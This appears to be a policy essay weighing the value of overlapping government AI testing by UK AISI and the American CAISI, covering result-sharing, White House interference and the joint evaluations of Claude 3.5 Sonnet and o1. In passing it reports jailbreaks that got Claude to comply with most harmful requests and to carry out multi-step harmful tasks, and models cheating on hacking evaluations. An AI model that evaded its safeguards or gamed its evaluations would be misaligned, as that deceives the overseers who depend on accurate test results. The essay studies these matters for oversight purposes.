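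Adding a testing institute creates a risk much like that of hiring a new guard. The guard gets keys to the building, and the institute gets access to a powerful model with its safeguards reduced. This can go wrong even if everyone involved is honest. The accident at UK AISI happened because a government was testing for danger.

Separate testers can also fail together because they use the same supplier. Irregular, one such supplier, told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers' models in the same testing environment. Governments could have the same problem if they hired the same contractor. UK AISI has already worked with Irregular on research into how much computing power hacking tests need.

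Sagan's point about people relying on each other seems to apply to advisers at least as much as to guards. British testers with two weeks for testing might leave nuclear and chemical questions to the Americans, who can call on specialists with access to classified information. The Americans might assume that Britain's larger institute had covered them. A medicines regulator has to approve a drug and may have to answer for the decision later. Neither AI institute has to approve a model, so neither has to check that somebody has covered everything. But a written agreement on who tests what could solve this problem, and critics of repeated tests want one.

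Greater risk-taking would have to come mainly from developers, since the institutes don't decide when a model is released. Suppose one institute misses 40% of flaws and two together miss 28%, so the second reduces undetected flaws by 30%. If the developer relies on the governments and does less checking itself, more flaws will reach the institutes. A rise of about 43% would cancel the benefit, because two institutes would miss about 40 of 143 flaws, as many as one would miss of 100. The developer would have to become much more careless for that to happen, but any added carelessness would make the second test less useful.

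UK AISI's accident suggests that testers can also become overconfident. The institute had let earlier models access the internet because it considered the risk acceptable, and it admitted that it was too slow to reconsider as models improved. It had also relied on the models' training to keep them within bounds.

Sagan's argument is also weaker for AI testing than for guarding a site. A bad guard can let a thief into a secure site, but if an institute tests a model safely, keeps the developer's secrets and finds nothing, the developer loses only time, as long as nobody treats the result as proof of safety. Sagan's argument gives governments reasons to control the most dangerous tests and to be modest about what a clean result means, but little reason to refuse a second opinion on low-risk tests.

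### Dividing the work

Governments that want fewer repeated tests have to decide what to share. *Looking Ahead*, a 2025 Oxford University policy brief by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, examines this question for UK AISI and the EU's AI Office. It distinguishes four options: working as one team, adjusting separate work to avoid overlap, only exchanging information, and staying apart. It also makes suggestions for evaluations.

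| | Do jointly | Coordinate | Share | Keep separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing tests | Tests for released models | Consistent ways to accredit those who design tests | Methods and tools | Tests that need very sensitive information or access |
| Running tests | Tests of released models | Clear rules on who tests which systems | Tools | Tests that use sensitive information or access |
| Interpreting results | Accept each other's results | Regular meetings | Interpretations | Repeat the interpretation when the methods are uncertain |

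By March 2025, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office had not carried out any technical evaluations and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. The AI Office could have gained a lot from British results and had little to offer in return except its legal powers. Those powers might have made sharing harder, since companies that volunteered information to a British research institute might not want it passed to a regulator that could fine them.

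The division in the table would save developers less time than it first appears. The proposed joint tests are for models already on the market, so they would take place after the rush before release. Tests of unreleased models usually involve sensitive access, and the brief mostly leaves these to each institute. Rules on who tests which systems could still reduce the number of institutes that ask for access, but each government would have to let another government test a model that its own citizens will use.

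Under mutual recognition, one government would accept another's test results instead of repeating the test, as some medicines and aircraft regulators do. Governments could still set their own limits on the risks they will tolerate while measuring those risks in the same way, as Thurnherr and colleagues suggested. For example, Britain might accept an American measurement of how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, but decide that the help is too great even if the United States considers it acceptable.

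Sharing results before a release is much harder to arrange. Thurnherr proposed that the British and American institutes ask two questions before they give any information to the whole International Network. The first is whether it could include a company's secrets, and the second is whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or threaten national security. Under this proposal, if either answer is yes, they would withhold the information from the network for now, though they might still share it with a trusted ally.

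By this standard, the institutes should freely share testing standards, software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed testing methods, forecasts and most test results, including those from pre-release tests of models now on the market. They should not give the network access to unreleased models or the results of tests on them.

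Withholding pre-deployment test results until a model is released is sensible for security, but it leaves little room for mutual recognition before release, when it would save the most work. Canada or Kenya can't rely on an American pre-deployment test if it sees the result only after the model has gone on sale. The United States and Britain could agree to recognize each other's tests, but most of the network would have to run its own tests before release or go without pre-release testing.

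Institutes are cooperating in ways that avoid this difficulty. In 2026, UK AISI agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, issued a joint statement with Germany, and worked with CAISI to assess the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Neither government had to give the other an American company's unreleased model for the Kimi assessment.

### What a government loses by accepting another's result

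Recognizing a foreign institute's results saves effort by skipping the second test, which was the reason for having a second institute. If one institute misses 40% of a model's flaws and nine other governments accept its results, all ten will miss the same flaws. Ten governments may appear to have reached the same conclusion when only one has tested the model.

Errors in the test would spread in the same way. If UK AISI had used the faulty runs from July 2026 to measure what the models could do, some scores might have been too low, because the instructions made the task look impossible. The institute has also found models cheating in all its hacking evaluations, and a model that cheats successfully may appear more capable than it is. Another government that received only the final score could not detect either problem.

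To avoid repeating tests, governments would at least need to see the details behind each other's results, which institutes don't always publish. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that UK AISI had tested 22 models, with 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards or carry out forbidden tasks, but had published only two detailed evaluations. It has published more since, but a foreign institute that wants to check the unpublished results must get the details privately or run the tests again.

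A country that stops testing also depends on its partner to continue. While UK AISI's riskiest hacking tests were on hold in August and September 2026, a government that had left this work to Britain would have had to find another tester at short notice, though CAISI could still test. One institute may be enough in an ordinary month, but critics who count only the duplicated work leave out the months when that institute has to stop.

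Thurnherr similarly conceded that if institutes avoid all duplication in research, they may create a "monoculture" in which everyone depends on the same methods, and that in a young field several institutes should examine some of the results. Thurnherr and colleagues also thought joint work was most suitable where strong evidence already existed and duplication mattered less. AI testing has little such evidence, especially about whether a laboratory result predicts what a criminal could do.

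One suggestion is to repeat only the interpretation of a test, which might keep some of the benefit of repeating the whole test with less work. One institute would run the test and give another the transcripts, the records of everything the agent did. The second institute could look for cheating, faulty instructions or dangerous behaviour without running the model again or connecting anything to the internet. The developer would have little extra to do, though the transcripts would need protection.

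In October 2026, after the accident at UK AISI, the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of what Mythos 5 had done. Anthropic's earlier accidents also suggest that preparing for an outside review can expose gaps in a company's own work before the reviewers report anything. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, it came across a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

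Sharing test transcripts can replace much of the checking that a second institute would do, but not its choice of what to test. If British testers never ask a model about a particular poison, American testers won't find its answer in the transcripts.

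## The case that a second government protects against the host state's politics

A foreign tester could be worth having even if it finds no dangers that the American institute misses. The American institute might discover that a model can help someone attack a power grid, then tell nobody outside the government because officials want the model on sale or want to keep the ability secret. A British team that has made the same discovery can still disclose it.

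Suppose the two institutes find the same 60 flaws in a group of models. If the American institute tells only its own government and the British institute publishes half, the public learns about 30 flaws instead of none.

A foreign tester protects against the host state's politics only if it can still access the models and speak freely when the host government silences or neglects its own institute. The events of 2026 suggest that the American government sometimes sidelines its institute and can also hinder the British one.

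### What changed at the American centre in 2026

In April 2026, the Trump administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, then removed him after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after it realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Some officials, unnamed in the reports, thought the dispute explained the removal.

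In May, the Commerce Department took down without explanation its announcement of CAISI's new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials had ordered the removal, according to unnamed sources cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government test their most advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to outside partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests. Some officials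 complained to the Journal that this gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

A week after the order, the Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, but praised Cairncross and described Trump's AI agenda as a "whole-of-government effort". The halt in publishing is less in doubt, because the Associated Press found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

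CAISI lost influence in other ways. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that in July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for sharing information about software weaknesses, and named several departments as participants but not CAISI. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned the same month. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while keeping his existing job.

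Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. Five Democratic senators had also written to the administration on 3 August, but their letter was about the undisclosed way officials decide who may use advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. By then, the White House had met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework without telling the public what was in it. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

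In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead. Its head, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, and the force answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry, but the article gives no example of this happening.

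### Reasons for secrecy and White House control

The administration had security reasons, unrelated to protecting companies, for keeping test results private. The instruction to stop publishing came when officials were increasingly worried about models that can carry out cyberattacks, such as Anthropic's Mythos. A criminal could learn from a detailed public assessment which model to use and what to use it for. Agencies whose job is to protect secrets may also design more realistic tests than a civilian centre, because they know more about real attacks.

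This is a good argument for withholding technical details but a weaker one for publishing nothing, because an institute can report that a model has a dangerous ability or poor safeguards without explaining how to exploit them. UK AISI did roughly this in its published account of its July accident.

The timing also counts against the official reason. The Journal's sources said the halt was supposed to last while the government implemented the June order. The voluntary framework was ready in August, but the centre was still not publishing in November. Officials may have had more work to do on the order, or may have decided they preferred the new arrangement. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

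Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He thought this would push aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. If he is right, the administration could neglect some dangers without hiding any results, just by giving the work to people focused on other dangers.

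The best case for reporting to the White House is that it might raise the centre's profile and its modest budget. In June, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do, but Transformer found that the centre's tests seemed to have little influence on the decision. People with better access to the president made that decision, and the centre might have had more influence if it had reported to one of them.

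But a centre with this kind of access would find it harder to contradict the White House. Congress could protect it better by writing its duties and funding into law, as the House bill would. CAISI would then have some standing even when the president's advisers disliked its results, although a determined administration could still ignore it.

### Whether the findings were lost or only withheld

There is much better evidence that American officials withheld findings from the public than that they prevented testers from making any. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was still testing models, and the Journal's sources agreed. CAISI also worked with UK AISI on the Chinese model Kimi K3, which came out in July, after the halt. If CAISI found a flaw in an American model's safeguards, it could probably still tell the developer, who could fix it.

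Keeping a flaw like that from the public might do little harm. Secrecy does more harm when the developer won't fix a problem, or when the danger comes from an ability that many models will soon have. Hospitals and power companies outside the United States can't prepare for a new kind of attack if only the US government and the developer know that a model can carry it out. Other scientists also can't check the American tests for mistakes.

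Companies usually publish a system card describing a model's safety tests when they release it, and these cards hint that CAISI's work may lack more than publicity. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less because it has fewer people, found flaws that the companies were not free to publish, or spent its time on classified questions instead of safeguards. The cards don't show which of these explanations is true.

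If the centre stays silent for long, it could eventually find fewer risks as well as disclose fewer. The Associated Press reported that staff had left, and scientists who want their work read may be reluctant to replace them. So far, no report has identified a specific danger that the centre found and officials suppressed.

UK AISI kept publishing during these months, releasing its account of the July accident in August and the results of its simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra in September. The public therefore had a government's test results for a leading American model while the American centre was publishing none. This is probably the best evidence that a foreign tester is valuable, although nobody outside the two governments knows whether the Americans had reached the same result.

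On 30 November, UK AISI published a more general warning, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's two directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times. Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His administration seems very unlikely to ask CAISSI to publish a similar letter.

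But the institute published the letter at Burnham's request, the Prime Minister's Office said, and the letter supported his plan to make AI safety the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It shows that a foreign institute can say things the host government doesn't want to hear when its own government approves. A finding that embarrassed both governments would better test whether the institute is independent.

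### The host can also cut off the foreign tester

The main objection is that a foreign institute depends for access to models on the same government it is supposed to guard against. If the White House can stop an American company from sharing a model with British testers, it can keep them from testing the model and reporting what they find.

The June export controls showed how far this power extends. For nearly three weeks, they required Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. On its face, that included British government scientists. ITPro reported that Anthropic ended the dispute by tightening its safeguards and offering the American government more early access (report linked in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Lau and colleagues note that the Commerce Department lifted the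 controls but kept "the right to reevaluate".

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reported that similar American organisations had received the model and that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Unnamed British officials worried that American companies were becoming protectionist.

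Anthropic didn't explain the decision to ITPro, but it seems to have been a restriction on foreigners in general rather than retaliation against UK AISI, which had published unflattering details about Mythos 5's behaviour about four weeks earlier. The Indian Express reported that the institute said in a September letter that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had the model.

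It is uncertain whether the White House was behind that restriction. In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the government would have to approve the companies' lists of partners for their most powerful hacking models. A White House official replied that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that a White House order had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The earlier reports didn't make this connection.

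On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Its unnamed sources said the request came from Cairncross's office, which had also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. A senior American official, also unnamed, defended the request to Politico, saying that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", as quoted by ITPro.

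This explanation is reasonable, since a government may want to know what a powerful hacking model can do before it lets even a close ally examine it. The British can also still test a model before release if the American tests finish early enough. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release only weeks earlier, so either the policy left time for a British test or officials didn't apply it to every model. In the September cases, however, the public heard about the request only after the models had gone on sale. If the companies had complied, the British had by then lost their chance to test the models before release.

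On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position and that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately comment. Butcher, describing the Telegraph report, credits the change to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

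The next day, Narayan confirmed publicly that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". His statement is the strongest evidence that the institute had access again, but he named a Google model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He didn't name the other models, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan was confident that the institute could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

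Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the real interruption may have been longer. Even a short interruption matters because developers release models often. The White House would also be most tempted to block the foreign tester when it was withholding information itself. In the example with 60 flaws, if it blocked British tests at random for a third of the models, the public would still learn about 20 flaws instead of 30. If it blocked them only for models with flaws it wanted to hide, the tests might reveal none of those flaws.

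Still, the foreign tester made the interference harder to hide. Staff at a national centre have to obey when officials tell them to stop publishing, and can't easily complain, but if officials cut off an ally, its ministers can lobby and its press will ask questions. The White House reportedly took less than three weeks to reverse its request to keep models from Britain, while the American centre had not resumed publishing after five months. This is only one case, and the British had to rely on persuasion.

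The White House cannot stop British testers from examining some models. Anyone can download a Chinese model with public weights, and UK AISI can test an American company's model once it is on general sale, though by then it is too late for the developer to fix problems before release. Foreign testing would be most useful on American companies' unreleased models, but those are also the models the White House can most easily withhold.

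### Britain's own reasons to be careful

Even when the White House leaves UK AISI alone, the institute has reason to avoid offending the companies it tests, because they give it access voluntarily. If it published a damaging report, it could get the company's next model late or not at all. The institute's managers would understand this even if the company made no threat.

The British government also wants support from the companies. In October, it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect disease outbreaks and help develop vaccines and treatments. According to a government statement reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

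The laboratory will be an independent non-profit, separate from UK AISI, so the companies are not paying their tester. Most of their contribution is their own product, which may cost them less to provide than its stated value. But ministers who have announced a laboratory that depends on two companies' models have a reason to stay on good terms with both. A minister could let the institute know that these relationships matter without either company asking. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

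Britain also hopes to make money from AI testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the government estimates the country's industry for checking AI systems could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and they want UK AISI to help British firms in this industry win customers. That might spread good testing methods, but it would give the institute another reason to care what AI companies think of it.

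The institute also depends on the companies for information. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the November letter, developers often use their strongest models internally for months before release, and outsiders may learn about them late. Many of the letter's figures on how much AI contributes to AI research came from the companies' own measurements. British scientists can interpret such figures independently but can't easily check them.

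Some of Britain's incentives could make it exaggerate dangers instead. Burnham has made AI safety the centre of his G20 presidency, and a frightening report would help him persuade other leaders. The November Budget put another £500 million into a group of projects that includes testing advanced AI and defending against AI-powered attacks. An institute has some incentive to alarm ministers if their worry brings it more funding. The letter's open statements of uncertainty make it less likely that it was simply meant to cause alarm.

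UK AISI's conduct so far is fairly reassuring. It published the details of Mythos 5's behaviour even though it needed Anthropic's cooperation, and it has continued to report weaknesses in models from the companies that give it access. But outsiders see only what it publishes, so they would probably not know if it had left out a result to keep a company happy.

### When two biased testers are better than one

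A second tester can be useful without being impartial, but the subjects it is reluctant to discuss should differ from the first tester's. Suppose two institutes know about the same 100 dangers, of which 50 would embarrass the host government and 50 would embarrass a developer. The host's institute discloses 10 of those that embarrass its government and 40 of those that embarrass the developer, so the public learns of 50 from it.

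Together, the two institutes disclose 66 if the foreign one has the same habits and decides independently, and 84 if it has the opposite habits. Differences help disclosure much as they help detection, except that here both institutes have found everything and differ only in what they are willing to disclose.

Britain and the United States have different biases on some subjects. The Trump administration wants to win a race against China and has described warnings about AI as a "hoax", while the British government wants an international agreement on AI safety. If a test showed that American voluntary commitments were not working, Britain would be more likely to publish the result. The Trump administration has less reason to soften findings about Chinese models, and CAISI has published assessments of two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

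Anthropic's dispute with the administration is another reason a second government's tests could be useful. If American officials exaggerated a danger to punish a company they disliked, a British test could show that the danger was smaller than they claimed. Such a check might have helped with the June export controls, since Anthropic described the problem behind them as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning a limited way around its safeguards. However, the same controls barred foreigners from using the models.

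The two governments are more alike in what they want from developers, since both want them to cooperate with tests, invest and share their technology. If a finding would offend a developer without embarrassing the White House, Britain may be no more willing to publish it than the United States. Their intelligence services may also agree about what to keep secret. If a model found an unknown weakness in widely used software, spies in both countries might prefer to exploit that weakness before disclosing it. UK AISI works closely with Britain's cyber security agency, and the interim director it appointed in September 2025 had worked at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency.

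The European Commission's AI Office might be more willing than UK AISI to criticise developers, because it has legal powers over them and so has less need of their goodwill. It has its own biases, including an interest in showing that European rules are necessary, and American officials could press it through trade negotiations. But with enough skilled testers, it could do more to expose dangers that developers would rather keep quiet than another institute that relies on voluntary access.

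The institutes' different biases also help readers decide what to believe. A warning from UK AISI about an American model is more convincing if the American centre, which has reasons to play the danger down, reports the same thing. Reassurance from the American centre is more convincing if UK AISI, which has reasons to warn of danger, agrees. While the American centre publishes nothing, readers can't make either comparison, so the British reports are less useful.

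## What joint US and UK tests of the same model have shown

Models that both governments have tested should give the clearest evidence of whether British tests add something to American ones. The two governments published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also described flaws that the two governments' institutes had found in their products.

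The 2024 exercises were only partly joint. The institutes advised each other on methods and on interpreting results, but each chose its own tasks, ran them itself and reported its own scores. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* called the tests "separate but complementary", and the headline of MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks. Because the scores are separate, we can see which institute found what. But the institutes seldom gave a model the same test, so it's often impossible to tell whether one overlooked something or never tested for it.

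US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a technical report on Claude in November, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and a similar report on o1 in December. The table gives the main scores from both reports. "Best other" is the highest score among the comparison models that the same institute tested.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
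| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US: improving AI models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: machine learning | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet: hacking, biology and software

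US AISI tested Claude's hacking ability with Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions. A challenge counted as solved if any of a model's ten attempts succeeded. The upgraded Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges, while the best of the other models solved 14.

UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. Experts graded each one by the skill it required. Fourteen were at "apprentice" level, the skill of someone who has worked in security for one to three years. Claude solved five of these, one more than its predecessor.

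The upgraded Claude scored slightly below its rivals in the American tests and slightly above them in the British tests. The average success rates in the American results imply that the old Claude was one of the models that solved 14 challenges, so the two institutes also ranked the old and upgraded Claude differently. But in both cases the difference was a single challenge, and US AISI described its gap as smaller than the measurement error. Either institute alone could have concluded that the upgrade was about as good at hacking as models already on sale, or a little better.

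UK AISI learned more than a success rate alone can show by having people help Claude with challenges it had failed. On one apprentice-level challenge, Claude couldn't write a working attack even after a tester supplied the correct strategy and part of the code. On a harder one, it reliably found two of the three weaknesses but couldn't exploit the most important one, even with hints. These results suggest a moderately skilled criminal would have gained little from Claude on those tasks. US AISI listed more work of this kind among its ideas for future tests.

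One advantage of the American test was that it gave a rough idea of how difficult a task Claude could manage. Cybench records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge in competition, though teams varied in size, and Claude solved none that had taken people more than 75 minutes.

Both institutes tested Claude on biology, but only US AISI's results are public. The institutes stated that UK AISI was not publishing its findings "at this time". US AISI gave Claude 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical research from a public set called LAB-Bench. Claude did much worse than human experts on questions about laboratory procedures, copying DNA and interpreting figures. It did about as well as the experts on questions about tables, and slightly better on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools.

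US AISI's biology questions covered ordinary research and left out knowledge of biological weapons. If UK AISI's biology tests covered more dangerous subjects, they may have revealed something that the American tests could not. UK AISI may instead have asked similar questions and got similar answers. In either case, it could have told Anthropic the results privately.

The institutes also tested whether Claude could help build AI systems, and their scores look very different. US AISI gave it nine tasks, such as improving a program that identifies sea creatures in photographs. Claude averaged 57% on a scale where 0% was the starting program's performance and 100% was the best human result. UK AISI's machine-learning tasks included fixing a faulty training run and removing duplicates from a large dataset, which would take a human expert about six hours. Claude succeeded in 5% of attempts.

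Claude might seem a competent AI engineer from the American score alone, but close to useless from the British one. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Claude got credit for partial improvement on the American test, while UK AISI counted an attempt as a success only if it scored above 80%. Together, the results suggest that Claude could often improve an existing system but rarely finished a hard task to a high standard. A single institute could have learned this by using both kinds of task.

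### Claude's safeguards

The institutes came closest to repeating each other's work when they tested Claude's safeguards. Both used requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful questions, in the same three categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and other illegal activities. Both then tried to get around the model's protections with jailbreaks.

UK AISI mainly used a jailbreak it had developed for the previous version of Claude. The unchanged jailbreak got the new version to comply with 78% of the HarmBench requests on the first attempt and 98% within five. The institute also used part of a private set of requests about crime, which it had written with advice from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Claude complied with 72% of the requests used from this set on the first attempt and 85% within five.

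US AISI tried four jailbreaks and graded the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers got the lowest grade. With each jailbreak, at least half got a 4 or 5, meaning that Claude gave comprehensive and accurate details. Both institutes concluded that people could routinely get around the safeguards, as earlier research had found with other models.

This agreement would be stronger evidence if the institutes had worked separately. One of the four American jailbreaks was the British one, and UK AISI had modified another. But US AISI didn't need British help to reach its conclusion, because the other two jailbreaks, both based on public methods, also worked at least half the time. UK AISI would also have reached that conclusion without American help.

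The institutes graded the answers independently, which provided a useful check. Both used AI models as graders, which make mistakes. UK AISI's staff reviewed samples of the answers that its grader had marked as compliant and agreed with more than 90% of the marks. US AISI compared its grader with staff on 50 answers, and they gave exactly the same grade on 32. If only US AISI had tested the safeguards, a critic could have blamed the result on an unreliable grader, but that is harder to argue because UK AISI's grader gave the same overall result.

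UK AISI, unlike its US counterpart, also gave Claude simulated software tools and asked it to carry out harmful tasks that needed several steps, such as fraud. Claude's average score on these tasks was about 6% without a jailbreak and about 71% with a simple one. The US tests had shown that Claude would answer forbidden questions, but not that it would also act on forbidden instructions.

UK AISI also tested whether its main jailbreak made Claude less capable, because some jailbreaks get a model to comply but degrade its answers too badly to be of much use. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude got 60.6% right without the jailbreak and 60.1% with it, so a criminal using this jailbreak would have lost almost none of Claude's capability.

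The test with tools is the best example in the 2024 reports of a second tester helping to detect risks, but it isn't strong evidence that the second tester had to be foreign. UK AISI contributed a useful test, which it had created with Gray Swan AI, and the time to run it. It had also released a version of the test to the public, so a US team with more time could have run something very similar.

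### OpenAI's o1: two rankings that disagree

In December 2024, the institutes reported on o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December. They tested it on hacking, biology and software but published no safeguard results. o1 did better than every other model on the American hacking challenges but worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the British ones. Neither gap is large enough to show that one of the institutes had misjudged o1.

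On the American challenges, o1 solved 18 of 40 and the best other models solved 14. It solved every challenge they did, plus four more. If the models were equally good, and each challenge that only one of them solved was equally likely to favour either, all four would favour the same model one time in eight. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than one time in 20, so o1's lead is suggestive but could be luck. US AISI's reported error margins of about eight percentage points on each score support the same conclusion.

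The evidence is better for cryptography. Only o1 solved the three cryptography challenges. It solved one in all ten attempts, while the four other models failed every time, which almost certainly reflects a real difference in ability on that challenge. The other two results are less convincing, because o1 solved one challenge in three of ten attempts and the other in only one.

The gap between the models is smaller in the British tests, and the published figures are inconsistent. In the results section of their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI gave o1 36% and Claude 46% on 13 apprentice-level challenges, but in the summary they gave both models 46%. Six out of 13 is 46%, but no whole number out of 13 gives 36%. Five out of 14 does, and UK AISI had used 14 apprentice-level challenges the month before, so someone may have mixed up the two sets. Even if o1 did score lower, the gap is only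 about one challenge, which could easily be due to chance.

At the easier level, o1 scored 79% and Claude 90%. If UK AISI used the same 29 challenges as in November, Claude solved three more challenges than o1. Some of these differences came from very few successful attempts. On one challenge, Claude succeeded once in ten attempts and o1 failed all ten. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all ten about 35% of the time.

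Even with enough challenges to rule out luck, two institutes could rank the same models differently if they use different mixes of challenges. Suppose model P solves 60% of cryptography challenges and 30% of network challenges, while model Q solves 20% and 50%. An institute that uses 30 cryptography and 10 network challenges would rank P higher, with 21 solved to Q's 11, while an institute that uses 10 and 30 would rank Q higher, with 17 solved to P's 15.

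| Set of challenges | P solves | Q solves |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cryptography, 10 network | 21 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| 10 cryptography, 30 network | 15 of 40 | 17 of 40 |

Both institutes have measured correctly, but neither score is a measure of hacking in general. Something similar may have happened with o1. Fifteen of the 40 American challenges were about cryptography. UK AISI sorted its challenges by skills such as finding weaknesses, exploiting them and working with networks. It had no cryptography category, although some of its challenges involved cryptography. Without the three cryptography challenges that only o1 solved, o1 would have led on the American set by 15 solved challenges to 14.

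Another possible explanation is that the early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Both institutes adjusted their software to help it recover from errors, but one may have succeeded more than the other. In a group of British tasks that required using tools that might contain bugs, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for o1-preview, an earlier version of the same model. If the tool problems held o1 back more in the British tests, part of the disagreement came from the testers' software rather than the model.

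Scores also changed when an institute tested the same model again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 57% on US AISI's tasks about improving AI models in November, and 49% in December, when the institute used it as a comparison for o1. By then US AISI allowed more attempts and more work in each, and it listed scores for eight tasks instead of nine. Claude's score on UK AISI's apprentice-level challenges rose from 36% to 46%. These changes are as large as some of the gaps between o1 and its rivals, so a difference between an American and a British score is weak evidence that either institute missed something.

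### What each institute added on o1

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* concludes that o1 was largely on a par with the other models, except for its extra ability in cryptography, which the American tests found. UK AISI's tests of discovering and exploiting weaknesses included no challenge that only o1 could solve, so UK AISI would probably have missed this ability if it had tested o1 by itself. This is evidence that a second government can find more, but here the host state's institute found the extra ability.

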